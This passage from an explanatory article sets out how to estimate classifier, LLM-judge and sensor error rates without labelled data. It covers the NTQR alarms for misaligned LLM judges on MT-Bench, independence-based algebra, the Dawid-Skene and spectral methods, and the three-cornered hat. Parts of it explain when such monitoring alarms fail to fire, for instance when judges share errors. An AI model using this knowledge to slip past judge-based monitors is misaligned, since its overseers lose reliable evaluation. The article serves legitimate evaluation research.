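A rough idea of the prevalence would have been enough to trigger the alarm and show which grader was at fault. An engineer who knew that at least 54 of the answers were wrong could have concluded that Mistral Large had caught no more than half of them. NTQR, a Python library that implements these alarms, lets users limit the calculation to the numbers of true labels they consider possible.

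Because this version of the alarm uses only each judge's totals, it misses two judges who give each label equally often but never agree. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that a fuller version, which counts the judges' pairs of answers item by item, can detect this. This works because, by the disagreement bound, the error rates of two judges who never agree add up to at least 100%, so they can't both be right more than half the time.

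### Twenty-five comparisons from MT-Bench

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two chatbots' answers and choose model *a*, model *b* or a tie. He used 25 comparisons that GPT-4, the benchmark's authors and at least two other human experts had graded. The experts' weighted vote served as the ground truth, which the alarm did not use. With three labels, 25 comparisons have 351 possible combinations of counts of true *a*'s, *b*'s and ties.

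The benchmark's authors chose *a* 5 times, *b* 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose *a* 4 times, *b* 18 times and a tie 3 times. (*No-Knowledge Alarms* swaps the two graders' names. An item-by-item table in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* shows that the totals of 5, 10 and 10 belong to the authors, though it gives GPT-4 five *a*'s and two ties.)

Corrada-Emmanuel reports that these totals set off an alarm for any required accuracy above about 46%, but his own counts contradict this. Suppose the right answers were *a* for 6 comparisons, *b* for 15 and a tie for 4. The two graders could then have done this well:

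| | 6 true *a*'s | 15 true *b*'s | 4 true ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench authors | 5 right (83%) | 10 right (67%) | 4 right (100%) |
| GPT-4 | 4 right (67%) | 15 right (100%) | 3 right (75%) |

Both would be at least two-thirds accurate on every label, so the alarm cannot go off at 50% or 60%. The alarm starts just above two-thirds, in line with the quick method, which gives (4 + 10 + 3)/25, or 68%. Counting the votes item by item doesn't help, because the paired counts in *No-Knowledge Alarms* are also consistent with these accuracies.

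The correction weakens the alarm considerably. The graders' votes prove only that at least one grader was no more than two-thirds accurate on at least one label. According to the experts' vote, GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties, an accuracy of 14% (the item-by-item table shows none). An engineer who required 60% accuracy on each label would have had no warning of this.

### Acting on an alarm, or on silence

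An engineer can't tell from an alarm which judge to replace. If 50 of the 281 arithmetic answers had been wrong, Mistral Large could have met the requirement, but GPT-4 Turbo could not. With the same totals and 237 wrong answers, the actual number, the opposite is true. GPT-4 Turbo had in fact failed too, but the engineer could not have learned this from the totals, even with the true count of wrong answers.

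The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret, because the judges may all be making the same mistakes. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once. One correctly working judge out of three does not guarantee an alarm, although the NTQR documentation states that it does. Claude Haiku was working correctly by the 50% standard, but its pairing with Mistral Large produced no alarm. A third judge that gave the same answers as Claude Haiku would not have changed that.

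The fault may also lie in the test. An alarm proves only that no answer key exists under which every judge meets the requirement, and one reason could be that the questions have no single right answer. Human experts on MT-Bench agree only about 80% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests that anyone who publishes an answer key based on experts' votes should also report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have had on every label, which would be more informative than an agreement rate. An engineer can also treat an official answer key as another judge's answers, but if that sets off the alarm, either the key or the judges could be wrong.

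Arithmetic therefore does not fully end the regress. As the guide to NTQR explains, the method replaces the problem of checking a subject with the problem of checking a test, and logic cannot establish that a test is valid or long enough. Length matters because the alarm concerns one batch. Corrada-Emmanuel is right that it has no false positives in the sense that, if it sounds, at least one judge did fall short on those items. But a judge that recognises 60% of ties in the long run will recognise fewer than half of the ties in a set of seven about 29% of the time, so a correct alarm on a small batch may be a poor reason to replace a judge.

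Corrada-Emmanuel writes that his demonstration cannot establish that these alarms make AI systems safer. He compares them to smoke alarms, which do not show what caused a fire. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* describes the library as currently suitable only for research and education, and as one part of a wider monitoring system. Finding out whether the alarms are useful would require running them on many batches with known answers, at the accuracies engineers require, and counting how many failing judges they miss.

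## Three classifiers that err independently

Checking votes for consistency yields alarms and ranges of possible error rates. To get a single error rate for each classifier, an engineer has to make an assumption about the errors, usually that they are independent. If one classifier is right on 80% of the true *b*'s and another on 70%, independence means that both are right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The votes of three classifiers are then enough to determine the prevalence and all six label accuracies, except that the two labels may be swapped.

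### Seven counts, seven unknowns

Suppose three classifiers label the same 1,000 items. Classifiers 1, 2 and 3 answer *b* on 240, 220 and 300 items, respectively. Classifiers 1 and 2 both answer *b* on 120 items, 1 and 3 on 128, and 2 and 3 on 114. All three answer *b* on 80. These seven counts determine how often each voting pattern occurs. The last two columns of the table show true labels that would produce these counts, but the engineer can't see those labels.

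| Answers of 1, 2, 3 | Items | Truly *a* | Truly *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a, a, a* | 522 | 518 | 4 |
| *a, a, b* | 138 | 130 | 8 |
| *a, b, a* | 66 | 58 | 8 |
| *b, a, a* | 72 | 58 | 14 |
| *a, b, b* | 34 | 14 | 20 |
| *b, a, b* | 48 | 14 | 34 |
| *b, b, a* | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| *b, b, b* | 80 | 2 | 78 |

Let $p$ be the prevalence of *a*, and let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be classifier $i$'s accuracies on *a* and *b*. If the errors are independent, the share of items on which all three answer *b* is

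$$f_{bbb} = (1-p)B_1B_2B_3 + p(1-A_1)(1-A_2)(1-A_3).$$

The other patterns have similar equations. Seven of the eight equations are independent, which is enough to solve for the seven unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues solved them by using computer algebra to reduce the system to a quadratic equation in the prevalence alone. One of its coefficients has more than a thousand terms when written out in vote frequencies.

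A shorter route, close to the one that Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) take in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, starts from how often the votes coincide. If the votes of classifiers 1 and 2 were unrelated, both would answer *b* on 24% × 22% of the items, or about 53. They actually do so on 120. Under the independence assumption, the true label is the only thing the votes have in common, so the excess must arise because some items are *a*'s and others are *b*'s. The covariance measures this excess:

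$$D_{12} = 0.120 - 0.24 \times 0.22 = 0.0672.$$

Similarly, $D_{13} = 0.056$ and $D_{23} = 0.048$. Now write $u_i = A_i + B_i - 1$, which is how much more often classifier $i$ answers *b* on true *b*'s than on true *a*'s. Independence implies that

$$D_{ij} = p(1-p)\,u_i u_j.$$

That gives three equations for four unknowns, $p$ and the three $u$'s. The count of triple coincidences supplies the fourth. Let $T$ be the third central moment, meaning the part of the triple coincidences that the individual counts and the pairs do not explain. Writing $f_i$ for classifier $i$'s share of *b* answers,

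$$T = f_{bbb} - f_1f_2f_3 - f_1D_{23} - f_2D_{13} - f_3D_{12} = 0.02016.$$

Under independence, $T = p(1-p)(2p-1)\,u_1u_2u_3$. Combining this with the covariances eliminates the $u$'s:

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{T}{\sqrt{4D_{12}D_{13}D_{23} + T^2}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{0.02016}{0.0336}\right) = 0.8.$$

The covariances now give $u_1 = 0.7$, $u_2 = 0.6$ and $u_3 = 0.5$. For each classifier, $B_i = f_i + p\,u_i$ and $A_i = 1 - f_i + (1-p)u_i$, so the results are:

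| | Accuracy on *a* | Accuracy on *b* | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 90% | 80% | 12% |
| Classifier 2 | 90% | 70% | 14% |
| Classifier 3 | 80% | 70% | 22% |

These match the hidden columns of the first table exactly, even though the errors there are only very nearly independent. (Perfect independence would require 78.4 of the 80 unanimous *b*'s to be truly *b*.)

Some of the estimates are more sensitive to chance than others. Suppose all three classifiers had answered *b* on 83 items instead of 80, a difference that chance alone often produces, with the other six counts unchanged. The estimated prevalence of *a* would rise to 83%, and classifier 1's estimated accuracy on *b* would rise from 80% to 85%, but its estimated overall error rate would fall only from 12% to 11.8%. Estimating accuracy on the rare label therefore takes many more items than estimating the overall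 error rate.

### Picking one of the two solutions

The mirror image of this solution, with 20% true *a*'s and error rates of 88%, 86% and 78%, fits the votes equally well. Corrada-Emmanuel proved in 2023 that there are no other solutions. The proof needs an exception, which he discusses as "blind spots", for a classifier whose answers are unrelated to the truth. Such a classifier's $u$ is zero, so its covariances vanish and the formula for $p$ becomes zero divided by zero. When a classifier is close to this case, a slight departure from independence can cause a large error in the estimates.

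His paper prints the formula with a minus sign instead of the plus, which gives a prevalence of 0.2 in this example. That value also solves the equations, but only if all three classifiers do worse than chance. Jaffe and colleagues' formula agrees with the plus sign.

The votes can't show which solution is right, so the engineer has to know something else, usually that most of the classifiers are better than chance. "Better than chance" here means that $u_i$ is positive, or that the classifier's accuracies on the two labels add up to more than 100%. This is different from having an error rate below 50%. If 80% of items are truly *a*, a classifier that is right on 90% of the *a*'s and 5% of the *b*'s has an error rate of only 27%, but it is worse than chance because its two accuracies add up to 95%.

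The covariances do show which classifiers are on the same side of chance. If classifier 3 alone were worse than chance, $D_{12}$ would be positive and the two covariances involving classifier 3 would be negative. The engineer would then know that classifier 3 was the odd one out, and the assumption would only have to settle whether it was the one bad classifier or the one good one. (If it is the bad one, the correct formula for $p$ is the one with the minus sign, because the product of the three $u$'s is negative.)

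A rough estimate of the prevalence can also show which of the two solutions is correct. In the Adult dataset, a benchmark of personal records, the rare label marks people who earn more than $50,000 a year, and Corrada-Emmanuel thinks it reasonable to expect that they will remain a minority. This only works when one label is clearly rarer. On the twonorm benchmark, the two solutions gave prevalences of 50.1% and 49.9%, so knowing that about half the items had each label would not have distinguished between them.

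The choice of extra information also affects which failures the engineer can detect. Suppose a software update swaps the output labels of all three classifiers, so they now answer *a* wherever they used to answer *b*. An engineer who trusts the classifiers will pick the solution with error rates of 12%, 14% and 22%, and conclude that *b* has suddenly become common. An engineer who instead knows that *b* is rare will pick the other solution and discover that all three classifiers are failing. Corrada-Emmanuel similarly says that when the engineer picks the solution by trusting the classifiers, the method monitors the environment and not the classifiers.

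### What majority voting would report

The simplest alternative is the naive method described earlier, which counts every disagreement with the majority as an error. Classifier 1 disagrees with the other two on the patterns *a, b, b* and *b, a, a*, which occur 34 + 72 = 106 times, so its estimated error rate is 10.6%. The estimates for classifiers 2 and 3 are 11.4% and 17.8%, and all three are too low.

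The hidden columns of the table show why. Classifier 1 made 120 errors. For 42 of them, at least one other classifier made the same mistake, so the majority was also wrong and the error went uncounted. On another 28 items, classifier 1 was right but the other two were wrong, so majority voting counted its answers as errors. Majority voting therefore counted 120 − 42 + 28 = 106 errors. The distortion is worse for individual labels. Majority voting puts classifier 3's accuracy on *b* at 80%, but its actual accuracy is 70%.

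Majority voting can still label items well. In this batch it mislabels only 70 of the 1,000 items, far fewer than the best single classifier. But when its labels are used as the answer key, their 7% error rate is large compared with the 12% error rate they are supposed to measure. Corrada-Emmanuel adds that majority voting provides no sign that its assumptions have failed, because its estimates are always possible values between 0% and 100%.

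### Other routes to the same figures

The algebra is recent, but the statistical problem is much older. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method improves on majority voting. It starts with rough labels, such as the majority votes, and calculates each judge's accuracies from them. It then uses those accuracies to work out how likely each item is to be *a* or *b*, recalculates the accuracies with these probabilities as weights, and repeats. Statisticians call this expectation–maximization, or EM. In the example, one round of reweighting changes the majority-vote estimates of 10.6%, 11.4% and 17.8% to about 12.1%, 13.2% and 20.6%, and further rounds approach 12%, 14% and 22%.

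EM and the algebra give the same answer here because they use the same independence assumption. With three classifiers and two labels, the statistical model has seven adjustable numbers to match seven counts, so the best fit is the algebraic solution whenever that solution is possible. When it is impossible, EM still looks for the best possible fit, but a careful user could notice the problem because the fitted model would not reproduce the observed vote counts. Jaffe and colleagues raise the separate objection that EM guarantees only a local maximum, which is better than nearby solutions but not necessarily the best one.

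Spectral methods avoid this difficulty and make better use of large groups of classifiers. If the classifiers err independently, the covariance of each pair is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier. Ten classifiers have 45 pairwise covariances, which ten numbers should explain, so much of the random error averages out. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi et al., 2014) used this structure to rank classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the two label accuracies. The method could not estimate the accuracies themselves, because pairwise covariances alone do not determine the prevalence.

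Jaffe and colleagues filled that gap by adding the triple coincidences. Ten classifiers form 120 triples. For three classifiers, they use the calculation above, dividing $T$ by $\sqrt{D_{12}D_{13}D_{23}}$, which gives 1.5 in the example, and converting the result into a difference of 0.6 between the prevalences of *a* and *b*. They proved that the error of the estimated prevalence is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. Knowing every true label would reduce the error for a given number of items but would not improve that rate. Their second method, which tries many possible prevalences and keeps the one that makes the observed votes most likely, was more accurate in simulations.

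Jaffe and colleagues' tests on real data are only indirect evidence that the estimated accuracies are right. In one test, ten classifiers sorted about 19,000 records into gamma rays and background noise. Jaffe and colleagues used the estimated accuracies to weight the classifiers' votes, and the combined answers had about 2% better balanced accuracy than those of Parisi's method, which clearly beat majority voting. But weights can be useful without being accurate, as the earlier example of nine language models showed.

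With more than two labels, the same method can handle each label in turn by grouping all the others together. This gives the prevalence of every label and each classifier's accuracy on it. But Jaffe and colleagues proved that the averages and covariances from these two-way splits are not, in general, enough to determine how often a classifier gives each wrong label. An engineer who needs to know how often a system mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian, and not just how often it misses cyclists, needs a method that uses the specific labels given by at least three classifiers at once.

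#### Two tests in two populations

Epidemiologists reached a solution that needs only two judges. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, gave two imperfect tests to two populations in which the disease was not equally common. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, explains how to use the design for classifiers. Two classifiers produce four voting patterns, and so three independent numbers, for each population. The six numbers match six unknowns: two accuracies for each classifier and one prevalence for each population. (Evans counts eight pieces of data, but the two totals are fixed, so only six are informative.)

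Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 from the example label another 1,000 items. Classifier 1 answers *b* on 450 of them, classifier 2 on 400, and both on 285. If their errors are independent and their label accuracies have not changed, the only solution apart from the mirror image is that 20% of the first batch and 50% of the second are truly *b*, and the two classifiers have the same accuracies as before.

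Dropping the third classifier requires assuming that accuracies stay the same across the two populations, which amounts to the label-shift assumption discussed earlier. No equations are left over to test this assumption. The populations must also differ in prevalence, because otherwise the second adds no new information.

If only one population is available, Evans supplements the data with prior beliefs about the classifiers. In his illustration, two classifiers label 150 items and agree on 140 of them. The data provide only three independent numbers, too few to determine the five unknowns, so he adds the belief that each classifier is probably still about as accurate as it was in testing. He then estimates the main classifier's accuracy at 93.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. That precision is not credible, because a sample of 150 items would leave a standard deviation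 of about 2 points even if all the true labels were known. The estimate also relies on the test results, even though it was made for fear that those results no longer applied.

#### One model, three parts of the input

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, applied the idea to a single model. Their method requires the model's input to have three parts that are independent given the true label, as the text, images and links on a web page might be. These parts take the place of the three classifiers. As long as they remain independent given the label, the method can estimate the model's error on data very different from its training data, even if each part's relation to the label has changed. But if the parts share another influence, such as the website's house style, the estimate can be wrong for the same reason as with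 three classifiers.

### Is Platanios's solution wrong?

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, used less information than any of these methods. They recorded only how often each pair of classifiers agreed, without noting which label the pair had agreed on. In terms of agreement, the earlier equation for disagreement becomes

$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij},$$

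where $a_{ij}$ is the share of items on which two classifiers agree, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their error rates, and $e_{ij}$ is the share that both get wrong.

Platanios and colleagues reasoned that if the errors are independent, $e_{ij}$ equals $e_i e_j$. The equation then simplifies to $2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$, and three classifiers give three equations for three error rates. In the example, the pairs agree on 78%, 71.6% and 70.8% of the items, which gives estimated error rates of 11.9%, 13.3% and 21.7%. These are close to the true rates of 12%, 14% and 22% but not exact, even though the errors on each label are almost perfectly independent.

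Corrada-Emmanuel noticed the discrepancy and called the solution incorrect, both in his 2023 paper on streaming algorithms and in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*. He is right that the solution does not follow from the kind of independence his method assumes. But "independent errors" can have two meanings, and the disagreement results from the difference between them.

Corrada-Emmanuel defines independence among items with the same true label, while Platanios and colleagues define it across all items pooled together. When one label is harder than the other, errors that meet one definition usually fail the other. In the example, classifiers 1 and 2 are each wrong on 10% of the true *a*'s, but on 20% and 30% of the true *b*'s. Independence within each label means they are wrong together on 1% of the *a*'s and 6% of the *b*'s, or 2.0% of all items. Pooled independence would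 mean multiplying their overall error rates, 12% and 14%, which gives 1.68%. The actual figure is higher only because both err more often on *b*'s.

The gap is small here but can be large. If three classifiers were each 99% accurate on *a* and 50% accurate on *b*, with errors independent within each label and 80% of items truly *a*, each would have an error rate of 10.8%, but the agreement formula would give 6.2%. Errors can be independent both within each label and across all items only if at least two of the three classifiers are each as accurate on *a* as on *b*.

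The solution follows algebraically from the assumption that Platanios and colleagues wrote down, but the assumption is harder to justify. Classifiers that work in completely different ways will still violate it if they all find the same label difficult. Platanios and colleagues also justify their choice of classifiers partly by noting that the features are "somewhat independent given the correct classification label", which supports independence conditional on the label rather than the independence of errors that their solution assumes.

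Every error rate in a finite batch is a ratio of whole numbers, and Corrada-Emmanuel's second argument is that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the square root in the agreement formula always produced one. It always does when pooled errors are independent, because the expression under the root is then the square of $(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)(1-2e_3)$. (*The logic of NTQR evaluations* also misquotes the expression.) The square root in his own formula gives a ratio of whole numbers for a similar reason. An irrational result does prove that the errors in a particular batch were not exactly independent in the pooled sense, but it does not show that the formula is wrong when they are.

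Platanios and colleagues tested the formula but did not rely on it. Their test used NELL, a Carnegie Mellon University system that learns facts from the web, and classifiers that decide whether a noun phrase names, for example, a river or a vegetable. One classifier used the adjectives that appear with the phrase, another used the verbs, and the third used the surrounding words. Across 15 categories with about 20,000 labelled examples each, the estimated error rates were off by an average of 2.82 percentage points, which is a lot when many of the true rates are below 10%. Some estimates fell outside the possible range.

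Platanios and colleagues then dropped the strict independence assumption. Four classifiers give 11 agreement rates but have 15 unknown individual and joint error rates, so infinitely many solutions fit. They chose the solution in which errors were as close to independent as the agreement rates allowed and every classifier was wrong less than half the time. The average deviation fell to 0.49 points. Part of the improvement may come from the fourth classifier, which used spelling and was not in the earlier test.

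The relaxed method did less well on a second task, in which classifiers used a brain scan to identify which of two passages of a novel someone was reading. The average deviation was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four of them. The most independent solution is a sensible guess, but the agreement rates don't show that it is the true one.

### Three benchmarks

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested their 2020 method on three datasets with known labels. They searched the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks for datasets with many items and little correlation between the features used for training. The tests therefore show how the method performs in favourable conditions, but they don't measure how often such conditions arise. The table compares their estimates with the true values for two of the datasets. The accuracies are for the more common label only.

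| | Twonorm, estimate | Twonorm, truth | Ring, estimate | Ring, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.505 |
| Accuracy of classifier 1 | 0.887 | 0.884 | 0.673 | 0.709 |
| Accuracy of classifier 2 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Accuracy of classifier 3 | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.610 | 0.708 |

On twonorm, every estimate in the table is within half a percentage point of the true value. Twonorm is an artificial dataset with independently generated features, so it is close to ideal for this method.

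The ring result is more worrying because nothing would have warned the engineer that it was wrong. Two of the three accuracy estimates are about ten points too low and the prevalence estimate is seven points too high, but all the reported values are possible. Only twonorm supports the claim in the paper's abstract that the accuracy estimates in the experiments with ground truth are "better than one part in a hundred". Yet the conclusion lists ring as one of two benchmarks on which the method worked.

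The third dataset, mushroom, produced an impossible answer: an accuracy of 1.001, or 100.1%, for classifier 1 on the less common label. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues count this alarm as a strength of the method, but they appear to have swapped the true accuracies for the two labels. The estimates and the true values must both reproduce how often each classifier gave each answer. By the estimates, classifier 1 gave the common label to 56.5% of the mushrooms. The printed true values imply 46.2%, but exchanging the two labels' accuracies gives 56.4%, and the same exchange reconciles the figures for the other two classifiers. With that correction, the estimates compare with the true values (in brackets) as follows:

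| Mushroom | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common label | 0.948 (0.916) | 0.877 (0.939) | 0.732 (0.742) |
| Less common label | 1.001 (0.814) | 0.848 (0.798) | 0.868 (0.782) |

The correction makes the alarm look more fortunate than reliable. The impossible estimate is almost 19 points too high, yet it exceeds the limit by only a tenth of a point. If it had come out at 99.9%, the engineer would have seen nothing wrong and put classifier 1's error rate at about 3%, when it was really 13%. (If the true values for ring are swapped as well, its ten-point errors compare different labels, but the error in the prevalence remains.)

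Another experiment, without ground truth, used the four systems mentioned earlier that assign anonymous identities to people who see online advertisements. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues turned these into two-label classifiers by labelling each record by whether the system had seen that identity before. They then solved the equations separately for each of the four possible groups of three systems. The estimated share of new users was between 79.6% and 80.0% in every group. The estimates for the least accurate system were about 61% and varied by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

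Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues take this consistency as strong evidence that the errors were independent and conjecture that nothing else could explain it, but an error shared by all the systems could. Suppose all four systems recognise devices instead of people, so that someone who switches from a phone to a laptop looks new to all of them. If their mistakes about devices are independent, every group of three will give the same accuracy estimates, which will be correct for devices but too high for people. Agreement between the groups is good evidence that the systems are responding to the same thing, but an engineer needs some other reason to believe that it is what they are meant to recognise.

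## Numerical predictions: error from pairwise differences

A prediction of a distance or a temperature is almost never exactly right, so we need to estimate the size of a system's errors rather than their number. The algebra is easier than for classifiers. Subtracting one prediction from another removes the unknown true value, and three systems with uncorrelated errors give three linear equations with a single solution, so there is no mirror-image solution to rule out.

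### Cancelling the true value

Suppose two sensors, like the range finders in the earlier example, measure the distance to the same obstacle. (A "sensor" here can be any system that outputs a number, including a trained model.) If the true distance is $t$ and the sensors' errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

$$(t + e_1) - (t + e_2) = e_1 - e_2.$$

This step assumes that both sensors are measuring the same true value, as Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues state in their 2019 paper. This assumption fails if, for instance, the obstacle moves between the two readings.

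A single difference doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Errors of 3 and 0 metres leave the same difference as errors of 1 and −2. Averaging over many readings is more informative. The square of the difference is $e_1^2 + e_2^2 - 2e_1e_2$, so if each sensor's errors average out to zero, the mean squared difference is

$$M_{12} = V_1 + V_2 - 2C_{12}.$$

Here $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances (average squares) of the two sensors' errors, and $C_{12}$ is the covariance of those errors (the average of their product). The covariance is positive when the sensors tend to err in the same direction and zero when their errors are uncorrelated.

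With two uncorrelated sensors there is one equation for two unknown variances. A third sensor brings the count to three equations and three unknowns. Suppose the mean squared differences are 5 between sensors 1 and 2, 10 between 1 and 3, and 13 between 2 and 3, all in square metres. Adding the two that involve sensor 1 and subtracting the other leaves twice its variance:

$$V_1 = \frac{M_{12} + M_{13} - M_{23}}{2} = \frac{5 + 10 - 13}{2} = 1.$$

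In the same way, $V_2 = 4$ and $V_3 = 9$. The sensors' typical errors are therefore 1, 2 and 3 metres, although nobody has independently measured the distance to any obstacle.

### When two of the sensors share errors

Now suppose that sensors 1 and 2 tend to err together, perhaps because the same fog affects both. Their variances are still 1 and 4, but their readings are closer to each other, so $M_{12}$ falls. An engineer who goes on assuming that the errors are uncorrelated gets these results:

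| True covariance of sensors 1 and 2 | $M_{12}$ | Estimate of $V_1$ (true value 1) | Estimate of $V_2$ (true value 4) | Estimate of $V_3$ (true value 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

A variance can't be negative, so the engineer can tell from the last row that something has gone wrong. With a covariance of 1, the estimate for sensor 1 is zero, which is wrong but would be possible for a perfect sensor. With a covariance of 0.5, the estimate is half the true value but looks plausible.

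The covariance makes the two sensors that share errors look more accurate than they are, and makes sensor 3 look less accurate by the same amount. In this example, the estimate for sensor 1 falls below zero only when the correlation exceeds 50%, because sensor 1's typical error is half that of sensor 2. If the two were equally precise, shared errors alone could never make either estimate negative. A negative estimate is a warning sign, but it is therefore least likely to appear when the two sensors are similar, which is also when shared errors are most likely.

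Errors that all three sensors share cancel from every difference, as noted earlier, so the estimates describe only the errors that remain.

### Bias

A sensor's bias is its average error. A bias common to all the sensors cancels in the same way, so no calculation based on differences can detect it. Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz therefore separate accuracy from precision in *Autonomous Geometric Precision Error Estimation in Low-Level Computer Vision Tasks* (2008). They use "accuracy" to mean how far a whole set of maps is shifted, tilted or stretched relative to the real terrain, and "precision" to mean the errors that remain after the best overall correction. They say that only precision can be estimated without ground truth.

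They also argue that accuracy is the easier of the two to fix, because the true positions of three points are enough to correct a whole map. That works when the map's error is a constant shift. Several models that learned the same mistake from the same training data may share an error that varies from one input to the next, and a few reference points would not correct that.

When only some of the sensors are biased, the average differences show that the sensors disagree but not which ones are biased. If sensor 1 reads 2 metres longer on average than sensors 2 and 3, sensor 1 may be reading long or the other two may be reading short. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues choose the explanation with the smallest total bias, ignoring signs. The table applies their rule to two cases, with all figures in metres.

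| True biases of sensors 1, 2 and 3 | Average of 1 minus 2, 1 minus 3, 2 minus 3 | Biases with the smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| +2, 0, 0 | +2, +2, 0 | +2, 0, 0 |
| 0, +2, +2 | −2, −2, 0 | −2, 0, 0 |

The rule correctly identifies a single biased sensor and measures its bias, but when two sensors are equally biased, it attributes the error to the healthy one, because one bias of 2 metres is a smaller total than two. In effect, the rule treats the sensor with the middle average reading as correct. With five sensors, it could correct two biased ones, but it would fail again if three had the same bias.

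The mean squared differences can't show which sensors are biased either. If the variances are 1, 4 and 9 as before, both cases in the table produce mean squared differences of 9, 14 and 13. Solving the equations gives mean squared errors of 5, 4 and 9. These are correct when sensor 1 is biased, since its variance of 1 and its squared bias of 4 add up to 5. When the other two are biased, the true values are 1, 8 and 13, so sensor 1 is the best but appears worse than sensor 2. An engineer can avoid this error by first subtracting each pair's average difference from that pair's differences, which gives variances of 1, 4 and 9 in both cases but no information about bias.

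### Many sensors, few correlated pairs

With more sensors, one can sometimes estimate the covariances instead of assuming that they are all zero. For $R$ sensors, there are $R$ variances and one covariance for each pair, or $R(R+1)/2$ unknowns. The mean squared differences give only one equation for each pair, or $R(R-1)/2$. Three sensors have six unknowns and three equations, and ten sensors have 55 unknowns and 45 equations. There are always $R$ more unknowns than equations, however many sensors are added, though this difference becomes a smaller share of the unknowns.

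Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz deal with the shortfall by assuming that only a few pairs of sensors have correlated errors. They borrow a technique from compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns when most of the unknowns are zero. They choose the set of variances and covariances that fits the equations with the smallest sum of absolute values.

This can work because a false solution usually needs many nonzero covariances. With ten sensors, overstating one sensor's variance by 2 while leaving the other variances unchanged requires adding 1 to its covariance with each of the other nine. With only three sensors, the rule can choose a false solution. In the earlier example with a covariance of 1.5, the absolute values in the true solution add up to 15.5. Variances of 0, 2 and 10, with a covariance of −0.5 between sensors 2 and 3, fit the same differences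 and add up to 12.5.

In their 2019 paper, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues test the method on ten synthetic regressors, which are programs that predict numbers. The true values were the pixel values of a 1,024 by 1,024 image, and each regressor output these values with artificial errors added. The algorithm had no information about which unknowns were variances and which were covariances. The researchers report that the noisier regressors could be used to measure the sixth, which was more precise, but they give no figure for how close the estimates came. Since they made the errors themselves, the test shows that the method can work when few pairs of regressors have correlated errors, but it doesn't show that real systems meet this condition.

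In their 2008 study, Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz used real data from four aerial photographs of desert at Twenty-Nine Palms, California. They used software to turn pairs of photographs into terrain maps. Matching photograph A to B gives a slightly different map from matching B to A, so the four photographs gave twelve maps. An automatic check discarded two. The other ten had estimated variances between 0.031 and 0.114 square metres, or typical errors of about 18 to 34 centimetres.

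The best evidence for these estimates is that the algorithm attributed most of the correlation to the five pairs in which both maps came from the same two photographs, although it had no information about which maps belonged together. The correlations for these pairs were between 0.38 and 0.73. But there was no ground truth to check the variances against. All ten maps also came from the same four photographs, and any error common to all of them would have cancelled in the pairwise differences.

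Like the three-sensor calculation, this method sometimes gives impossible answers. When Corrada-Emmanuel and Schultz applied it to a patch of only 5 by 5 points, it returned a correlation of 30 between two maps, although a correlation can't exceed 1. This didn't happen with a patch of 10 by 10 points. They call the assumption of few correlations "an experimental assertion" and say it can't be proved mathematically.

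### The three-cornered hat

Clock builders have long used the three-sensor calculation, which they call the three-cornered hat, because they can only measure a clock against other clocks. In 1974, Gray and Allan's *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* applied the formula for $V_1$ to three clocks. It replaced the ordinary variance with one based on how much a clock's rate changes from one interval to the next, so a constant error in the rate cancels out.

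Gray and Allan checked the method on a computer simulation of eight atomic clocks over 800 days. One clock was about ten times as stable as the others, and the method still estimated its stability almost correctly by comparing it with them. In a test on real clocks, they estimated the noise of a hydrogen maser and of a group of caesium clocks separately. The sum of the two estimates nearly matched the noise they measured when they compared the maser with the group directly. An error common to the maser and the caesium clocks would have cancelled from both figures, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

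They did not consider the need for independent errors a serious limitation. They reasoned that if a clock's stability is important enough to measure, someone has probably isolated the clock well enough. They attributed negative variances to chance, though shared errors can also cause them. An engineer who gets a negative figure therefore needs to know how much the estimate would vary by chance. According to *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018), there was still no rigorous way to calculate that variation more than forty years later.

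Isolation is more plausible when the clocks are physically apart. *Laser fractional frequency instability at 4×10^-17* (Parke, Clulow and colleagues, 2026) compares three highly stable lasers at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The new laser was in a building about a kilometre from the other two. Over periods of 5 to 20 seconds, its frequency varied by about 4 parts in $10^{17}$, and the others' by 5.5 and 7 parts. A disturbance shared by the two older lasers would have made the new one look worse, as happened to sensor 3 in the earlier example, so it could not explain the new laser's low instability.

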